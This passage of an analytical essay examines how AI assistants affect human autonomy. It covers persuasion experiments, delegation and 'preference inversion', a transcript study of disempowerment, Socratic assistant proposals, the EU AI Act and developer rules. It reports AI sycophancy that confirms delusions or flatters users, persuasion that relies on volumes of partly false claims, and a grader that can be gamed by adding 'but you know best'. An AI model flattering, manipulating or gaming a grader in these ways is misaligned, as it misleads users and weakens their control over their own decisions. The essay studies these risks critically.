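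| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | Additional shift produced by AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Those limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across thirteen groups of conversations, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate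 claims accounted for only 75 per cent. People were hardly any more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of the claims were false.

If false claims persuade as well as true ones, the participants were responding to apparent reasons and could not tell which were real. They are in the same position as Connie, whose sums were right but whose investment company had lied to her. That is a serious weakness, but the AI did not create it, since the number of claims also predicted which humans were persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cannot say why the number matters. People may treat a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to them. The second explanation is compatible with governing oneself.

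So the experiments show influence, and that people are bad at screening out falsehoods in a fast conversation. They don't show that anyone lost the ability to reconsider. A simple test would be to tell participants afterwards which claims were false and see whether their ratings moved back.

The experiments also provide little evidence about attachments. The debaters chose the ten positions they expected to argue most persuasively, and few people build their lives around a view on one policy. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's shift among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level too small to detect. Most of these changes apparently never became part of anyone's settled outlook. In the fourth experiment, which tested behaviour, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.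 The AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than canvassers from a firm that used to fundraise for the charity, but about four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI which position to argue for, so a judge should find out what instructions Joan's assistant had. If a chain of care homes supplied the assistant, she has a complaint even if every claim it made was true, because the chain's interest determined which claims she heard. If nobody told the assistant what to argue for, the judge can check a few of its claims, wait a week, and then ask Joan to explain the case for the care home without its help. He can also ask her to respond to her sister's weakest point and her own strongest objection. The decision is hers if she can still defend it.

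### Delegation

Joan may never have the argument, because she may just ask the assistant what to do. She starts by asking it to word a difficult message to her sister. By autumn it writes all her messages, tells her when to call the doctor and plans the meals. She is delighted and wouldn't want to go back, so she passes Frankfurt's test, but she risks losing the ability to decide without the assistant.

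Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, offer a theory of how relying on AI assistants could change what a person wants. Each time she hands over a task, she gets less practice at it, usually without noticing. Eventually she passes a threshold after which taking the task back is hard, because she has lost confidence as well as skill. The last stage is "preference inversion", in which she experiences her dependence as a preference.

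Margondai and colleagues have no new data, but they cite a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. After several months of routinely using AI, the doctors found fewer precancerous growths when they worked without it. The studies they cite are mostly observational or preliminary, and they call the evidence "convergent rather than conclusive". They also accept that people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. None of the studies they describe is about deciding how to live, so it is a guess that using AI weakens that skill too.

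Preference inversion is a real possibility. The unwilling addict who gives up after ten years and accepts his craving has undergone something like it. But the idea is dangerous because it can lead a judge to treat contentment as evidence of harm. Many people are glad they no longer do their own accounts, and nobody needs to intervene. The judge should ask whether Joan handed her decisions to the assistant while she could still make them herself, and whether she could take them back. If she can manage without the assistant for a fortnight, even if she grumbles, her delegation looks like a convenience. If she can't answer her sister's message without it, she has lost an ability, whether or not she misses it.

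What she delegates also matters. If she has decided to apologise and asks for help with the wording, she delegates only the means, but if she asks whether to forgive her sister, she delegates the end as well. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats the delegation of consequential choices as a warning sign, along with repeated requests for confirmation. It recommends looking at how a relationship with an assistant develops over time, because each reply may be harmless on its own.

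Some assistants may soon act before anyone asks them to. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, discuss a proposal that an assistant should do only what its user would expect. This safeguard may be weak because, as they point out, the assistant also helps to form the user's habits. If Joan sends an assistant's drafts for a year, she may come to expect her messages to sound the way the assistant writes them, and every new draft will then meet her expectations.

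### What a transcript can show

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such effects in real use. Two of the four authors worked at the time for Anthropic, which makes Claude. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They define an assistant as disempowering a person to the extent that it makes her beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less authentic, or her actions less in keeping with her values. The first part belongs with rational self-governance and the other two with authenticity. They deliberately exclude lost abilities unless the loss affects one of these, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has a satellite navigator does not count as disempowered.

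A transcript seldom shows what happened to the user afterwards, so the researchers mainly rated each conversation's potential for distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. They also looked for signs that distortion had occurred, such as expressions of regret.

| What may be distorted | Example of severe potential | Share with severe potential | Share with signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
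| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user leaves moral judgement to the assistant throughout | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

These are small percentages of a very large number of conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software. Assistants that distorted beliefs usually did so by agreeing with the user, and rarely by inventing facts. The beliefs were most often about what somebody else was thinking, so Joan's conversations about her sister would be typical. The figures are rough. The classifier's rating was within one level of the human rating more than 95 per cent of the time, but on a four-level scale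 it could still have often confused mild with moderate.

Sharma and colleagues also studied over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when their value judgements or actions seemed to have gone against their values. This makes sense, because people don't notice that a belief they hold is false, but they do notice regret. The results also suggest that training an assistant on such ratings might make it worse. Companies also train assistants with preference models, which predict the answers people will like. In a separate test with 360 artificial prompts, however, one of Anthropic's preference models neither encouraged nor discouraged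 the disempowering answers.

It is harder to tell from a transcript whether someone's values are authentic. Sharma and colleagues define values as deep principles that guide a person's judgements across many situations, unlike passing preferences. They think each person has to discover her own values, so an assistant that substitutes its judgement for hers may disempower her even if its judgement is good. They admit that transcripts usually don't reveal a person's authentic values, so they measured the potential for disempowerment instead.

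Sharma and colleagues' best evidence of actual distortion is regret. Some users sent messages that the assistant had written, and later told it things like "it wasn't me". But the messages had often led to rejection or a quarrel, and people tend to disown choices that turn out badly. If the recipient had replied warmly, the same user might have said that the assistant had found the right words. And a user whose values an assistant had thoroughly changed would have nothing to regret, like Beth after the dean's intervention. So we can learn very little from the absence of distorted value judgements in the December sample, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge.

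A longer record would help. Suppose Joan told the assistant in March that a promise to a parent is sacred, and in June asks it to fill in the care home's forms without mentioning the promise. The transcripts would show a change, but someone would have to talk to her to learn whether she had reconsidered, been persuaded or become too tired to go on. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews and studies that follow people across conversations. Until someone does that work, their results are good evidence of how often people put themselves at risk of losing some autonomy, but weak evidence of how often they lose it.

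### An assistant that asks questions

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, proposes that assistants behave more like Socrates. He thinks modern life presents more decisions than people can handle alone. People who refuse AI's help may become ineffective, while those who accept it may end up living by its priorities, in a kind of "autocomplete for life".

Koralus uses "autonomy" to mean owning one's judgements, about both facts and what to do. He argues that a question can change a person's judgement without making it any less their own. Suppose a man defines knowledge as justified true belief, and someone asks him about a woman who looks at her watch at noon and believes it is noon. The watch has stopped, but it happens to show the right time. Most people conclude that she doesn't know the time. The man gives up his definition because he can see for himself that it fails,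 and it makes no difference who asked.

Koralus says such a judgement is in "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek for questioning, if the person would keep it no matter which of an appropriate range of questions she considered. His model for an AI assistant is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure the student has faced the main questions and doesn't mind if her answers differ from the tutor's.

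Suppose the care home rings on Thursday to say a room is free and Joan must reply by noon on Friday. At eleven that night she asks the assistant whether to take it. If it asks what she thinks a daughter owes her mother, she may reasonably feel that it is wasting her time, because a friend would tell her what he thought.

Koralus does not expect people to examine every choice. He says they need surroundings in which a quick answer is usually one they would keep after reflection. For example, a man who has stocked his fridge sensibly can eat what is in it without reviewing his diet. By the same reasoning, a direct answer is compatible with Joan's autonomy if she would stand by it after considering the questions that matter. The assistant can't be sure that she would, so it could tell her what it thinks and why, then add one question, which she can ignore, about whatever is most likely to change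 the answer, such as what her mother wanted when she was well.

Sharma and colleagues were stricter when they tested the preference model. They counted a direct answer to a request for a value judgement as disempowering, while a refusal or a question about the user's own values could pass. That standard would penalise the friend too. They also noticed that their grader sometimes approved of advice only because it ended with something like "but you know best", so a designer could satisfy such a grader by adding that phrase, without giving users any more control.

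One deeper problem with the proposal is that whoever chooses the questions can steer the answer. An assistant that asked Joan only about her back and her sleep would push her towards the care home as effectively as one that argued for it. Koralus recognises that questions can manipulate people, and requires the assistant itself to seek the truth. He also wants users to own their assistants and choose which communities' questions the assistants draw on. That would protect Joan from being steered by a company, but it wouldn't stop her from avoiding questions she finds awkward.

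Second, some attachments don't depend on having answers to questions. If Joan can't bring herself to accept the room, and doesn't wish she could, more questions may only upset her. Frankfurt would say that she has already found out what she cares about. Although Koralus talks about ownership, his test favours judgements that withstand questioning, so it is closer to rational self-governance than to Frankfurt's view. It requires Joan to respond to her own reasoning, whatever conclusion she reaches. Koralus reports no trial of a Socratic assistant, and it is unclear whether people would put up with one, given how much they like being agreed with.

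### The rules in force

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act (2024) has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The ban applies only if the distortion leads someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

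The phrase about informed decisions follows the standard of rational self-governance. The Article applies whether or not a person recognises her wants as her own but, like the draft that critics attacked in 2023, only if her behaviour changes. It would cover an assistant that lied to Joan about the care home and so led her to move her mother somewhere dangerous. Sycophancy is harder to bring under the Article. The company could say that nobody meant to manipulate her, since training on users' ratings can produce flattery that no one planned. A regulator might answer that a false reassurance is deceptive even if nobody planned it, but would still have to show significant harm. Delegation mostly falls outside the Article, because Joan hands over her decisions without the assistant using any banned technique.

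Developers have also published rules for their own assistants. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, applies different standards to influence and to reliance. Claude should influence people by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass their reason. This fits Kant's view of autonomy as rational self-governance. Its standard for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection, which is a test of authenticity. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can just write it. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it and also help them find other sources of support.

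This division suits the three patterns quite well, since sycophancy and persuasion affect a person's reasons, while people often have good reason to delegate. Its weak point is preference inversion. If Joan depends on the assistant, she may endorse her dependence because of its effect on her confidence. The assistant should instead consider what she would have said before she began relying on it, though it may have no record of that.

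The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells its assistant not to flatter users or pursue an agenda of its own, whether by manipulating them or by leaving out relevant facts. These rules protect a user's access to reasons. The Spec also forbids the assistant to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself. This rule is closer to the relational theorists' view than to Frankfurt's, because it protects Joan's ties to other people whether or not she would endorse giving them up.

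Both documents describe what a company intends. Sharma and colleagues collected their main sample before Anthropic published the constitution, so that sample can't show whether the published rules made any difference. Outsiders can test at least the rule against flattery by describing the family lunch to an assistant in Joan's words, then starting a new conversation and describing it in her sister's. If the assistant tells both women that they were right, it is not following the rule.
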